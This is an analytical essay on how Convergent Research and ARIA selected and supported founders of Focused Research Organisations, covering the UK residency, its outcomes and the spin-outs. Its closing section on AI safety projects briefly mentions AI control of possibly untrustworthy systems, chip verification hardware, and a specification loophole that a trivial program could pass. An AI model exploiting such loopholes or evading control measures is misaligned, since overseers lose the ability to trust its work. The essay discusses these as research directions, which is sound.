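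ARIA concentrates on what it calls opportunity spaces, underexplored areas of research that it thinks could transform society, such as brain interfaces and programmable plants. In May 2024, it asked outside organisations to propose ways of turning research in these areas into practical benefits. ARIA's *Meet our Activation Partners* (2024) names the nine it picked from nearly 200 proposals. Convergent was one of them, and its job was to develop one or two FROs.

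Pranay Shah, who manages the scheme at ARIA, later explained the thinking behind it in *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026). ARIA assumed that Britain had many scientists who could become entrepreneurs with the right support, and that the country lacked help in turning risky ideas into organisations more than it lacked good science. With Convergent, it wanted to find out whether FROs could thrive in Britain and advance ARIA's areas in a way that nothing else could.

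The residency reversed Convergent's usual process. Convergent normally hears about a project, judges it, and then looks for a donor who might care about it. Here the funder came first, then the subject areas, a suggested budget and a launch date, and finally the founders. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA* describes this as more or less its first attempt to study a funding agency's areas for gaps and help "create a performer". ARPA-style agencies use "performer" to mean a team they pay to do research, usually one that already exists.

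Candidates therefore had the main advantages of an open call, but only if their projects fitted one of ARIA's areas. The projects also had to be ones that ARIA's ordinary programmes could not achieve, because either the topic was out of scope or the work needed a new organisation.

ARIA's programme directors, who run its research areas, helped evaluate the applicants. Mary Wang, Convergent's head of strategic initiatives, told Shah that this gave the scheme the "institutional gravity" to persuade excellent scientists that Britain was the best place for an FRO. That is plausible, but Wang was praising a funder in the funder's own article.

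### How Convergent chose the teams

Convergent Research held a webinar for applicants on 31 January 2025, and the selection then went as follows:

1. Applicants could send in a concept paper, which was optional but strongly recommended.
2. They submitted a five-page proposal on the technical approach, the expected effects and the plan of action.
3. In April, selected teams had an online pitch and interview of about an hour with a panel of experts, who considered both technical merit and leadership potential.
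4. On 15 May, the finalists spent a day with Convergent and ARIA in London.
5. In late May, Convergent invited the successful teams to join the residency.

The finalist day's schedule gives the best idea of how the organisers judged people. According to Convergent Research's *Call for UK FRO Proposals*, teams spent the morning developing part of their concept in a workshop and discussing their ambitions and key assumptions with staff from both organisations. In the afternoon, they prepared a pitch while Convergent interviewed them about their strategy and team make-up. Each team then had five minutes to present to an audience that could include ARIA's leadership.

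A day like this should let staff see things they can't see in a proposal, such as who spoke for the team, whether the founders agreed on the main risk, and how much a pitch improved in two hours. Convergent has not published its scores or said how it weighted each part, so it is unclear whether a strong leader with a mediocre plan could beat a weak leader with a good one.

Convergent's teaming platform matched applicants who had similar interests and different expertise, but the timetable was tight. Strangers who met there after the webinar had at most three months before the interviews to agree to run an organisation together and to write a proposal for it.

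### Six months alongside a job

The residency began in mid-June with a week together in the UK and then ran mostly online. Convergent asked each founder for about 20 hours a week, with four or five hours of scheduled sessions and 10 to 15 hours of work on the proposal. In return, each participant could receive £20,000, and Convergent paid travel expenses for up to two people per team. Over 26 weeks, the £20,000 comes to about £38 an hour, equivalent to a full-time salary of £80,000.

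Each team also had a mentor. Convergent Research advertised for someone who had led a technology startup, a scientific institute or a major research project, or who had funded and advised such work (*Mentor & Advisor, Science Entrepreneurship*, 2025). The mentor would meet every team weekly, introduce the founders to useful people, arrange for a panel of scientists to review each plan, and help prepare the final pitch. Convergent expected this to take 10 to 20 hours a week. If one person did it for all five teams, each team got two to four hours of the mentor's time a week, including preparation.

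The founders had to organise a roadmapping workshop in their own field. In Convergent's other mapping work, its staff usually convene these workshops and potential leaders attend as guests. Hosting is good practice for founders, because an FRO leader has to persuade busy people to help with a tool that does not exist yet. The workshop and the user interviews also gave each team a first list of people who might adopt the result.

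Specialists in law, finance and operations taught some of the sessions. The founders had to decide whether their FRO would legally be a subsidiary of a nonprofit, an independent nonprofit, a company, or a nonprofit that owned a company. Convergent warned that the British FROs would differ from its American ones in legal and operational structure, so it would not necessarily employ their chief executives.

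The residency lasted six months, but at 10 to 15 hours a week, each founder had the equivalent of about six and a half to ten full-time weeks to write a plan. The published terms do not include a budget for experiments. A team whose main risk was technical, such as whether a modified alga would survive in a real coral, therefore had to rely on existing results or on whatever its members could do in their regular jobs. The residency could test whether someone could plan an FRO, but it was not the full-time, funded test of a project's riskiest assumption that Marblestone and Gamick would like donors to pay for.

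It ended with a pitch day at the National Theatre in London in December 2025. Convergent had originally planned this for early 2026.

### From nearly 100 applications to two launches

ARIA counted over 90 proposals, and Convergent reports nearly 100. Five teams entered the residency and two of them launched FROs.

| Stage | Number | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 90 to 100 | |
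| Teams in the residency | 5 | About 5% |
| FROs launched | 2 | About 2% |

The number of teams that reached the interviews or the finalist day is not public, so it is unclear whether most applicants were rejected on their written applications or at those later stages. The 2% is also a poor guide to any one founder's chances, because some applicants probably proposed projects that did not suit an FRO or did not fit ARIA's areas. A founder whose project met both conditions would have had better odds.

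The 40% launch rate is even weaker evidence about the training. ARIA had said in advance that it would fund one or two FROs, so the rate could not exceed two out of five, however good the teams were. Even if one ignores that limit and treats the five teams as a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of teams that launch runs from about 5% to about 85%.

ARIA and Convergent reached the top of their target range by finding two plans they were willing to pay for, which was not certain at the start. But the same agency set the target and decided whether to fund the projects, and a launch means only that a project was funded. It will take years to find out whether neuroscientists and ecologists use what the two teams build.

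Both teams launched in the quarter Convergent had asked for, a little under 15 months after the webinar and about ten months after the residency began. A founder who applied in March 2025 and won would have waited about 13 months for money to build anything. That is close to the 14 months that NSF's X-Labs timetable implies, although the British founders started paid planning within about three months of applying.

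Fifty Years, a venture capital firm and another of ARIA's partners, runs a British programme that trains startup founders. After 15 months it had supported 86 scientists and engineers. According to Shah, they had started 26 companies, which had raised over £7.5 million in total, or roughly £290,000 each. The two FROs received an average of £10.5 million. A startup programme can let many founders try and see whose companies survive, whereas a funder of FROs has to make most of its choice before anyone has built anything.

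The training cost little compared with the awards. If each of the five teams had two paid participants, their stipends came to £200,000, about 1% of what ARIA then awarded. Staff, travel and workshops would add to this, but even several times that amount would be worth spending to avoid one bad £10 million award.

### What became of the five teams

ARIA's autumn 2025 newsletter, *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation*, describes each project in one line. Convergent Research's invitation to the pitch day, *UK FRO Residency Symposium*, gives the title of each pitch. These two sources and the launch announcements identify all five projects, but the leaders of only two.

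| Project | Named leaders | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping how connections in a living brain change | Mehmet Fisek | Launched as Meridial with £14 million |
| Measuring and forecasting the condition of ecosystems | Kaja Wasik, Tosca Tindall and Molly Blank | Launched as Echo Labs with £7 million |
| Heat-resistant algae to help corals survive warming | | No public launch |
| AI software for finding and using environmental data | | No public launch |
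| Hardware for governing AI | | No public launch |

#### Meridial

Fisek's team is building microscopes that could follow individual connections between brain cells in a living mouse for long periods. Neuroscientists usually study these connections in slices of dead tissue, which show them at a single moment. With the new microscopes, researchers could watch how the connections change when the animal learns, develops a disease or receives a drug. ARIA expects the main practical use to be better drug testing for disorders of the brain and nervous system.

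Fisek is a neurophysiologist who has developed methods for recording from the nervous systems of crabs, fruit flies and mice. His published biographies list no earlier company, so he fits ARIA's idea of a scientist who needed support to become a founder. ARIA calls him Meridial's founder, but Convergent Research's *Mehmet Fisek* calls him a co-founder and does not name the other founder. He may therefore be a weaker example of a successful solo founder than ARIA's account suggests.

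The project is also close to Convergent's interests, since E11 Bio works on the same broad problem. Even in an open call, organisers find some subjects easier to judge than others. ARIA also has a research area on brain interfaces, so Meridial probably had well-informed supporters in both organisations.

#### Echo Labs

Wasik, Tindall and Blank compare their aim with weather forecasting. Ecologists collect data slowly and at great expense, store it in incompatible forms, and use models that poorly represent how an ecosystem changes. Echo Labs plans to combine large-scale measurement with machine learning to produce a continuously updated model that could give people enough warning of an ecosystem's decline to act.

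Wasik, the chief executive, was already an experienced entrepreneur before the residency. Venture Café London, which hosted the launch event on 31 March 2026, says she co-founded two companies, Gencove and Variant Bio, and helped secure about $150 million in funding. She then worked with an investment firm on a £300 million technology fund. The residency may have taught her how an FRO differs from a company, but she could perhaps have raised money for some version of the idea without it.

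Convergent Research (2026) announced both launches in a press release on 21 April and described each award as "initial". The suggested budget had been £10 million to £14 million, so Meridial received the maximum and Echo Labs less than the minimum. Echo Labs's £7 million is about $9.5 million at $1.35 to the pound. A typical American FRO can spend $350,000 per employee per year, and at that rate the award would pay for about nine people for three years. Unless Echo Labs is much cheaper to run, its leaders will probably have to raise more money during the project, which Marblestone and Gamick consider especially hard for an FRO.

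The announcements contain no numerical targets for either team. This is a little surprising, since Shah quotes Gamick as saying that the residency was meant to test whether features of FROs such as quantitative technical milestones could work in Britain. The grant agreements may well include numerical targets.

#### The three teams that did not launch

ARIA and Convergent have not explained why they passed over the other three projects, and no public record shows what the founders of those projects did next. Convergent may have good reason to keep their names private, because founders who kept their jobs during the residency might not want their employers to learn that they had planned to leave.

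Three of the five projects were about the environment, and ARIA may have chosen the winners partly to avoid spending both awards on the same broad subject, though nothing public confirms this. If that was a factor, the coral and environmental data teams were competing mainly with Echo Labs, and their plans could have been good enough to succeed in another year.

The idea behind the AI hardware project is to build features into computer chips, or the equipment around them, that let outsiders check how an AI developer is using the chips. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* describes possibilities such as a chip that proves where it is and a secure device that limits how fast chips can exchange data. Two countries with a treaty on AI could use such features to verify that the other was complying, without seeing its private data. ARIA and Convergent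 do not say which of these features the resident team wanted to build.

Other funders and policy organisations have shown interest in an FRO of this kind. Longview would consider funding one, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended a publicly backed effort that could be an FRO. But Longview expected to award only $2 million to $10 million in total, across several kinds of work. Even the full $10 million would have been less than the £10 million at the bottom of Convergent's suggested range. No public document links the resident team to either organisation.

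One faint sign suggests that Convergent has not given up on these subjects. In March 2026, Venture Café's page for the launch event listed genetic engineering, connectomics (brain mapping), AI and climate as areas covered by the work of building British FROs with ARIA. This could mean that projects on corals or AI hardware were still active, or it could just be a summary of the residency.

### What founders could learn from each other

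Before the residency, Convergent developed founders one at a time. A founder might get excellent advice, but staff had to provide much of it afresh for each project, and the founder often had no one at the same stage to compare notes with. Convergent still warns people who send in ideas that creating an FRO is "often a stochastic process", meaning that much depends on chance.

Marblestone told ARIA that a cohort would let Convergent develop better teaching materials and let founders absorb skills from their peers. He hoped they would form habits that Convergent's most successful teams had shared:

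- acting quickly
- running rigorous experiments
- working towards milestones
- involving early users
- planning credibly for what happens after the FRO ends

Peers probably help most with the parts of the job that do not depend on the science. Someone who wants to protect corals and someone who wants to build microscopes both have to hire an operations manager, explain a delay to a funder and ask potential users awkward questions. Residents in this cohort could also learn from people who had done such work before. ARIA says the residents included former startup founders, leaders of research institutes and co-founders of independent research organisations, as well as university faculty and scientists from industry.

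The arrangement was also awkward because the five teams were supposed to share what they knew and celebrate each other's successes while competing for one or two awards. A founder with serious doubts about a sensor might have preferred to discuss them privately with the mentor. Convergent could reduce this problem by bringing in several funders, so that one team's success would less obviously reduce another's chances.

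### Whom a part-time residency suits

Founders could keep their jobs during the residency, so a professor or senior engineer could explore an FRO without resigning first. That seems fair, because otherwise five teams would have had to give up their salaries when at most two could win.

The format is much harder on people with little free time. Someone with a 40-hour job would have worked 60 hours a week for six months, which is difficult for anyone raising small children or caring for a relative. Some participants would also have needed their employer's approval. Convergent scheduled the sessions around British time and required several trips to the UK, and winners had to be ready to live there in 2026. A founder could have left a job to plan full time, but £20,000 would have had to cover six months of living costs for them and any family.

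The organisers also learn less about a founder's commitment this way. Giving up evenings and weekends shows some determination, but many people who enjoy planning an organisation would hesitate to resign a permanent post to run it. ARIA and Convergent do not say whether any team dropped out when its members had to decide whether to resign.

Participants could answer many of these questions, but they have published very little about the residency. In the launch announcements, Fisek and Wasik discuss their science but not the residency. The claims that it worked therefore come from the two organisations that ran and paid for it.

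The University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations* (2025) announced in December that Gemma Milne would lead a study of the cohort, using interviews and documents to follow how the new organisations take shape. She will also look at whether Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, needs to change its rules on which organisations can apply for grants. This matters to a leader like Wasik, who may need another source of money before her award runs out. The study is under way, but the university has announced no findings so far. Its partnership with Convergent's British arm should give Milne good access but means the study is not fully independent. Interviews with the three teams that did not launch would probably be the most valuable part of the study.

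Convergent seems to intend to continue the UK residency. In an undated job advertisement, *Partner, UK Partnerships & Programs*, it seeks someone to run the residency, find promising ideas in British universities and recruit founding teams. The new partner would launch FROs with "ARIA and other funders". More funders could allow more than two winners, but founders might again have to start planning before they know who will fund them.

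## Supporting leaders after launch, and what the results show

Before the money arrives, a founder mostly plans and persuades, which scientists practise for years by writing grant applications. Afterwards, the founder has to hire a dozen or more people, buy equipment on incomplete information, and tell colleagues to drop a method they like. Marblestone and Gamick see weaknesses in some founders that start to matter at this stage, including slow decisions, perfectionism and trouble managing a growing staff. They point out that graduate schools rarely teach scientists how to run large projects.

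Slow decisions cost more in an FRO than in a university. A professor who can't choose between two microscopes can often let a student try each for a year. An FRO with 20 people at $350,000 each per year spends about $135,000 a week, so a month with everybody waiting for a decision costs nearly $600,000.

Perfectionism may be harder to unlearn because it is often sensible in academic work, where a mistake in a published paper can hurt its author's reputation for years. But when an early version of a shared tool breaks in another laboratory, the team learns what to fix while the engineers are still there. Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists that traditional journals are probably too slow to be central to an FRO during its active years. The teams therefore rely heavily on preprints, papers posted online before peer review.

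Growth is difficult even when everything else goes well. The invented insect project grew from 8 people to 18 in its second year. A leader can follow the work of 8 people by talking to them, but has to rely on managers to follow the work of 18. The leader has probably never hired a manager before.

### Coaches, experienced hires and shared services

Marblestone and Gamick now recommend that FRO leaders have executive coaches and bring in operational and technical heads with industry experience early on. A coach helps the leader get better at the job, while an experienced colleague can take over part of it immediately. The colleague is probably more useful in the first year, since an FRO may have only five years and a scientist can't become a good manager in a month. At E11 Bio, for example, Penman runs daily operations for a founder who came straight from graduate school.

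Convergent also provides some services centrally, so that each FRO doesn't have to build its own:

- **Personnel.** Convergent handles some human resources work for all of its FROs. A 20-person team that hired its own personnel manager would spend 5% of its positions on that job.
- **Inventions.** Its staff help with technology transfer, meaning the patents and licences that let other people use what a team has made.
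- **Suppliers and experts.** It keeps a list of vendors it has already checked, and introduces teams to specialists in many fields.
- **Payroll.** It presumably runs the payroll and accounts for the teams whose leaders it employs.

Leaders can also get advice from board members and from their peers at other FROs. Peers don't vote on the leader's future, so a chief executive who thinks the main instrument may never work might tell a peer long before telling the board. A chief executive might confide in a coach for the same reason, but Marblestone and Gamick do not say whether conversations with coaches stay private. It would be sensible to settle this before the coaching starts.

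Each FRO also recruits an impact committee of experts who offer advice and contacts to help get its output into use, alongside the usual scientific advisory board. For a dataset on drugs, the scientific board might ask whether the measurements are accurate, while the impact committee might know which companies and public databases would adopt them. Marblestone and Gamick compare this to how the US government's research agencies for energy and health employ people specifically to move inventions out of the laboratory. They think an FRO has to do something close to product development, because showing once that a tool works does not get people to use it.

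They do not compare FROs that had coaches, early industry hires or impact committees with FROs that did not. Their advice comes from watching about ten launches. That experience is a reasonable basis for measures like coaching that cost little compared with a budget of $7 million a year.

### What Convergent can do from the board

A startup founder who owns most of the shares can be almost impossible to remove. An FRO's founder lacks that protection because, as Marblestone told Clearer Thinking in 2023, running an FRO does not bring ownership, or control in the same sense.

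Marblestone and Gamick say that Convergent can "guide reconfigurations of an executive team" at its FROs. Of Convergent's powers over its FROs, this one matters most to a founder, but it is also the vaguest. It could cover anything from hiring a chief operating officer to dismissing the founder, and Marblestone and Gamick do not say who has the final vote.

The clearest public case of a leadership change is Busa's handover at EvE Bio. He stayed on as chief scientific officer, so this looks much more like a change of role than a removal, though it is unclear who first suggested it. Marblestone and Gamick mention "difficult transitions in their strategy and personnel" at FROs, so there have probably been other changes, but they do not name any founder whom a board replaced or any project that a board stopped or redirected.

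They say that a culture of optimism and commitment to the mission helps teams through such transitions. It probably does, but the same culture could make it harder for anyone to say that a project should end. Convergent also has reasons to avoid saying so, because closing an FRO would disappoint donors and count against the model. An outside board member with no stake in Convergent's reputation could help.

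### What the FROs have produced

Marblestone gave the fullest list of results in the Federation of American Scientists interview in late 2025. He does not always name the organisation behind a result, but most are easy to identify from the result's subject. The table lists his claims beside the aims of the same FROs.

| FRO | Result that Marblestone claims | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | A 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of measuring proteins | A 100-fold improvement |
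| E11 Bio | New methods for mapping brain circuits | Mapping a brain's wiring for a hundredth of the cost |
| EvE Bio | The largest released map of how drugs interact with their targets | A map of the whole "pharmome", the full set of these interactions |
| [C]Worthy | A global atlas of how well one method of ocean carbon removal works | Open tools for trustworthy carbon removal at large scale |
| Cultivarium | Preprints on automated laboratories that get DNA into unfamiliar microbes | Making the world's diverse microbes usable in research |
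| Forest Neurotech | New brain interface devices in human studies | Sensing and influencing activity across the whole brain |

The protein result is the most specific. If the 27-fold figure uses the same measure as the 100-fold target, the institute still needs about a 3.7-fold improvement to reach the target. The 27-fold figure may describe the same advance as the nearly 30-fold increase in samples run in parallel, but running more samples at once does not necessarily cut the cost by as much.

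Suppose a sample costs $100 in machine time and $20 to prepare. Running 27 samples together cuts the machine cost to about $3.70 per sample, but preparation still costs $20. The total falls from $120 to $23.70, a fivefold saving. A 27-fold saving would require preparation to become much cheaper too. Marblestone doesn't define cost-performance, and he could also be counting an increase in data per sample. A prospective user would want to know the full price of a finished measurement.

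E11 Bio's result is further from its target. Marblestone's statement that its methods "could help" make it affordable to map a whole mammalian brain is a forecast. A team that can trace neurons accurately in a small block of tissue may still be far from mapping a whole brain affordably, because the cost of slicing, imaging and computing grows with the volume.

Marblestone said in 2023 that E11 Bio's team would be reviewed about halfway through, two to two and a half years in, against intermediate milestones such as how large a piece of brain it could measure and whether it could see the circuits. The review should have taken place by the time of the 2025 interview, but he did not give its outcome there.

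EvE Bio has released a dataset, so outsiders can check it by comparing its results with the known targets of well-studied drugs. "Largest" refers to the number of interactions EvE Bio measured, not to how often the measurements are right or whether anyone has used them to find a new treatment.

[C]Worthy's atlas estimates how efficient ocean alkalinity enhancement would be in different parts of the world. This method adds alkaline material to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. The estimates could help a company choose a site or a buyer of carbon credits reject an exaggerated claim. But they presumably come from ocean models, since nobody has tried the method everywhere, so field trials will have to show how accurate they are.

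Cultivarium's preprints show that the team is sharing its methods, but reviewers may not have examined them yet. Marblestone defends this approach by saying that journals would slow the work down. That is fair, but it leaves the checking to others. The best test of a tool is whether a laboratory with no connection to its makers can get it to work.

### Forest Neurotech's studies in people

Forest is the best documented by outside sources, because a British hospital trust is running the human study and has to register it. The device, Forest 1, uses ultrasound to detect changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. According to the Health Research Authority's public summary, *Forest-1*, the study will include up to 30 patients at a single site. It is limited to patients who are missing a piece of skull, because bone blocks the ultrasound. The researchers will place the device on the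 scalp over the gap and try to model mood, attention and a type of learning from rewards.

The study is exploratory, and its summary states that patients should expect no immediate clinical benefit. ARIA (2025), which is funding it, also announced that the study would examine safety and tolerability. When Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust won the grant, it was more hopeful, though about later versions of the device. The lead surgeon said the team would look at whether the device could improve patients' symptoms, and the trust predicted that it would eventually be small enough to implant in the skull.

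The study has started. Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Head injury survivors help us understand the brain* describes two of the first participants, who matched happy faces to words while the device scanned them. The article now gives the planned number of participants as about 20 and reports no results.

This makes part of Marblestone's claim premature. He said that FROs had put brain interfaces into human studies with "unprecedented speed and safety". The interview appeared on 12 December 2025, five days before the date on the ethics committee's favourable opinion on the British study. He may have had other human studies in mind, but he doesn't name them. His claim about speed is easier to defend. Convergent Research's *Forest Neurotech* gives the FRO's founding year as 2023, so the FRO got ethical approval for a new device within two to three years of its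 founding.

Forest's work is also distinct from the academic research on ultrasound brain imaging, which began earlier and has continued without Forest. Rabut, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Functional ultrasound imaging of human brain activity*, imaged a person's brain through a skull implant that lets ultrasound pass. Norman, Forest's founding chief executive, was one of the lead authors. Lin, Callier and colleagues (2026), in *Functional ultrasound imaging through a human cranial window*, reported in July that they could tell, more often than by chance, which finger one participant was moving. Their preprint lists no Forest affiliation.

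So a university group could prove and refine the principle, but Lin and colleagues note that such ultrasound probes usually connect to equipment the size of a desktop computer. Forest's distinctive contribution seems to be a compact, wearable device. This illustrates the division of labour that Convergent describes, in which academics show that a measurement is possible and an engineering team makes it practical.

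Reading and influencing the whole brain is much further off. Lin and colleagues write that the method still can't image through an intact skull. The signal in their study also peaked six to nine seconds after the participant saw the cue, because blood flow responds slowly. That delay is fine for studying mood, but it would make controlling a computer cursor frustrating.

### Endings and new companies

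In 2023, Marblestone gave two reasons for closing an FRO when its task is complete. Endowing a permanent institute would multiply the cost to the donor, and people in a permanent institute start to worry about who directs it and how to get tenure, whereas a deadline keeps an FRO's team concentrating on the tool. He accepted that some form of the project could continue afterwards. A brain-mapping team might sell its services and grow into an institute, or a software project might shrink to a small foundation that maintains the code.

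Marblestone did not name the few FROs that had become new nonprofits by late 2025. Convergent Research still listed all ten of its American FROs in April 2026, so the new nonprofits are probably among those ten. It is therefore hard to tell from the list which have finished and which are still in their original form. Most would not have reached the end of a five-year term by then.

Marblestone expected the first major commercial spin-outs soon, and one appeared within five weeks. Merge Labs, which Norman and Aflalo co-founded with Sam Altman of OpenAI and others, announced $252 million in funding on 15 January 2026. Merge Labs is "reportedly" a spin-off of Forest, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026).

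Forest's third founder has started a competitor. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Biederman founded Bridge Neurotech this year and has raised $13.5 million for a wearable device that reads the brain by ultrasound. Bridge plans to read the brain through the skull, which Lin and colleagues said in July was not yet possible. Its first study accepts healthy adults, whose skulls are intact, so it should provide an early test of whether this works. Bridge will license chips from Butterfly Network, whose technology Forest also used. Constantin does not describe Bridge as a Forest spin-off.

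All three founders started companies within about three years of Forest's founding. Together, the two companies have raised about $265 million, more than five times the budget of an FRO at the top of the typical range. Forest has continued, and its British trial is still under way.

Convergent can reasonably count this as a success, because charitable money paid for an early device and private investors are now paying to develop the field much further. But Convergent also tells people with startup ideas to go to investors. A sceptic could say that if investors will put $252 million into brain interfaces, Forest never needed charity. The sceptic could add that donors such as Eric and Wendy Schmidt and Griffin Catalyst took the early risk, while others will own the companies.

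Marblestone answered a version of this objection in 2023. He said that an FRO might eventually lead to billion-dollar companies, but that trying to guarantee this and capture all the value from the start would be "shooting yourself in the foot". A team may need to work openly with scientists for some time before anyone knows the best uses. Whether that applies to Forest depends on what investors would have funded in 2023, before the device existed, which can't be tested now.

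It also depends on what Forest shares. In its launch announcement on Business Wire, Forest promised to share its tools, research and discoveries with the wider scientific community. If university researchers can get the device or its designs and data on reasonable terms, the donors have received the public good they paid for, whatever happens to the companies. But the donors will have funded the early stages of two startups instead if most of the useful knowledge has left with the founders.

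The departures also complicate Marblestone's claim that FROs have proved they can "attract and retain top talent". Forest attracted three people whom investors value highly, but kept their full attention for a fairly short time. Convergent's rules about full-time commitment apply at launch, so future grant agreements could say what happens if a founder wants to start a company in the third year.

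### What this says about choosing leaders

These results suggest that Convergent may be good at choosing leaders, but they don't prove it. Forest's founders were impressive before Convergent backed them. Norman had worked on ultrasound imaging of the brain at Caltech, and Biederman, by his own account, had developed the chip that Neuralink used in its first implants. Many funders would have picked them. To show skill in selection, Convergent would have to find people others overlooked, or choose better than other funders do from a similar group.

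Convergent's record has no comparison group, because Convergent has not published what became of the people it turned down. The record would look much less remarkable if half of them built equally good tools elsewhere, and better if almost none did. The three or four projects it rejected as too dangerous would not help with this comparison, since it did not reject them because of their leaders.

Even a complete record of the ten American FROs could owe a lot to chance. If ordinary competent leaders succeeded with 40% of projects of this kind, ten of them, each running one project, would produce six or more successes about 17% of the time by luck alone. An observer who saw six successes could easily credit the selection process by mistake.

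It is also difficult to separate a leader's contribution from the project's prospects. Slavov and Specht's 2018 paper and Lean's existing users gave two of the FROs a head start, and an average leader might do well with either project. An excellent leader can also spend five years finding out that a project's scientific idea doesn't work, and donors may wrongly blame the failure on their choice of leader.

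The better Convergent's support is, the harder it is to judge from an FRO's success whether its leader was well chosen. If coaching, experienced deputies and an attentive board work as intended, they should help weaker leaders succeed.

Investors are among the few judges outside Convergent's own circle, but they are not entirely independent. OpenAI, which Altman runs, is among Merge's backers. Bridge's smaller round is probably better evidence that outsiders think well of a former FRO founder. But investors are judging who can build a profitable company, and they have no particular reason to care whether the same person would be good at making a free public dataset.

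Outside critics such as Azoulay and Nintil have focused on the wider model, not on how Convergent picks people, though Nintil's point that institutions are hard to compare applies directly.

On Convergent's side, Marblestone answers doubts about the model by pointing to the people and donors it has attracted. This support shows that Convergent has persuaded many well-informed people, but most of them had to decide before there were results. Rodriques replies more cautiously that the FRO model is "still an experiment, or really many experiments". That is fair, since Convergent is about five years old, but people learn more from an experiment if they write down what they expect beforehand.

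Marblestone and Gamick's own standard for success would also take a long time to apply. They want a "scaled revolution" across an entire field, like the one that followed cheaper DNA sequencing. That revolution took about two decades. On that timescale, Convergent wouldn't learn whether to prefer professors or engineers until the 2040s, so it needs earlier evidence.

### Records that would allow a test

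Convergent probably already has much of the necessary information in its files. The most useful records would be:

- the scores that interviewers gave each finalist, with separate scores for the leader and the project
- what the rejected finalists were doing three and five years later
- projects that passed the scientific screening but found no donor
- each FRO's original milestones, later changes to them and the reasons for those changes
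- every change of chief executive, who proposed it and how the work went afterwards
- how many outside laboratories use each tool or dataset, and for what

The projects without a donor would make the best comparison group. Convergent's staff thought they were scientifically promising, and some failed mainly because no available donor cared about the field. The archaeologist's plan for dating pottery is one example. If the leaders of these projects usually found another way to build their tools, Convergent's choice and support mattered less than they appear to. The comparison would be imperfect because donors also turn people down for good reasons and these candidates never wrote a full proposal.

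The British residency offers a much smaller version, in which the unfunded teams had the same training as the winners and also wrote full plans.

Convergent could get an answer sooner by collecting written forecasts. Before each launch, every interviewer could estimate the chances that the team will pass its first go/no-go point, that the founder will still be chief executive after three years, and that ten outside laboratories will use the output by the end of the project. Convergent has launched about two FROs a year, so 30 finished projects would take more than a decade. But five interviewers making three forecasts per launch would produce 30 forecasts a year, some of which would come due within 12 months. Forecasts for the same project would not be independent, but Convergent could start to see which interviewers judge people well and whether leadership scores predict anything that project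 scores do not.

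## What the process implies for leads of AI safety projects

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Some of this work resembles an FRO's. In a directed safety project, a team under one lead builds a specified thing for others to use, such as a device that proves where an AI chip is. Like an FRO's founder, the lead has to plan the work, hire engineers and answer to donors. Convergent's methods might help funders find such leads, if they are in short supply.

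### How scarce safety leads are

The most detailed recent evidence comes from MATS, which runs an AI safety research fellowship. In late 2025, it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. A major bottleneck for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even well-funded organisations mostly hire people who need little supervision.

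The interviewees also had trouble recognising such people. They relied heavily on references from trusted colleagues who had worked with a candidate. Some said a three-month fellowship project was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

Supervising researchers is only part of running an organisation with a $10 million budget, so these interviews are indirect evidence about founders. MATS also chose the organisations itself and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. When a reader asked how well its 2024 report's findings had held up, the author replied that MATS had not specifically checked.

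*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material, concludes that people in the field report difficulty finding leaders and founders, but that no systematic data confirm or refute this. The field has no shortage of beginners. The review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

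Some funders seem to agree that leaders are scarce. Evan Miyazono runs Atlas Computing, a small nonprofit that tries to start organisations to deal with neglected AI risks. In *Atlas Computing updates* (2026), he wrote that many grantmakers lament the lack of organisations with the right skills, contacts and approach. He had an interest in saying so, because he was raising money to create such organisations.

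Better evidence of a shortage of capable leads comes from a large funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *Navigators Incubator* pays people a salary for six months to two years while they develop a plan, ideally for a project that could grow to $10 million or more. Coefficient would have little reason to do this if capable leads were already sending it enough good proposals. But it might lack good plans as much as people, and the programme is meant to produce both.

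Marblestone and Gamick could still be right that FROs can attract talent. A biology FRO can recruit from a field with many experienced scientists, while AI safety is young and most of its newcomers are junior. If that explains the difference, the best place to look for safety leads may be older fields such as computer security, chip design and software verification.

### Which safety work suits an FRO

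The table rates several kinds of safety work on Convergent's main tests, which are whether the output can be defined and whether no one else is likely to build it. The ratings are judgements, not findings from the sources.

| Kind of work | What a team could hand over | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software | A tool that helps people state exactly what a program must do and check that it does it | Good |
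| Hardware assurance | A device or chip feature that shows outsiders how a data centre is using its chips | Good, if chipmakers or governments will adopt it |
| Shared evaluation data | Tests of dangerous behaviour, with human results for comparison and a method for making new tests | Good, if somebody keeps the tests up to date |
| Protecting AI models from theft | A design for a secure data centre that any developer could copy | Mixed, because AI companies have their own reasons to pay for security |
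| AI control, or getting useful work from a system that may be untrustworthy | A shared test environment and a set of tested procedures | Mixed, because researchers are still working out the methods |
| Open conceptual questions, such as what it would mean for an AI system to share human values | Nothing the team could specify in advance | Poor |

Verified software has the clearest precedent in Lean. A programmer writes a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program satisfies it. Much of the difficulty is in writing the specification. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

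A team could build a tool that finds omissions like this one, and outsiders could test it on specifications with known mistakes, counting how many it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. But nobody can write a complete specification for "does not manipulate the user", so a successful project would protect some software without making AI systems safe in general.

Hardware is also fairly easy to test. Donors could give an independent team of attackers six months and a fixed budget to defeat the device. Getting people to use it is harder, because a chipmaker gains little from letting outsiders inspect its customers' work unless a government or treaty requires it. The lead would need to understand export rules and diplomacy as well as chips, or find a co-founder who does.

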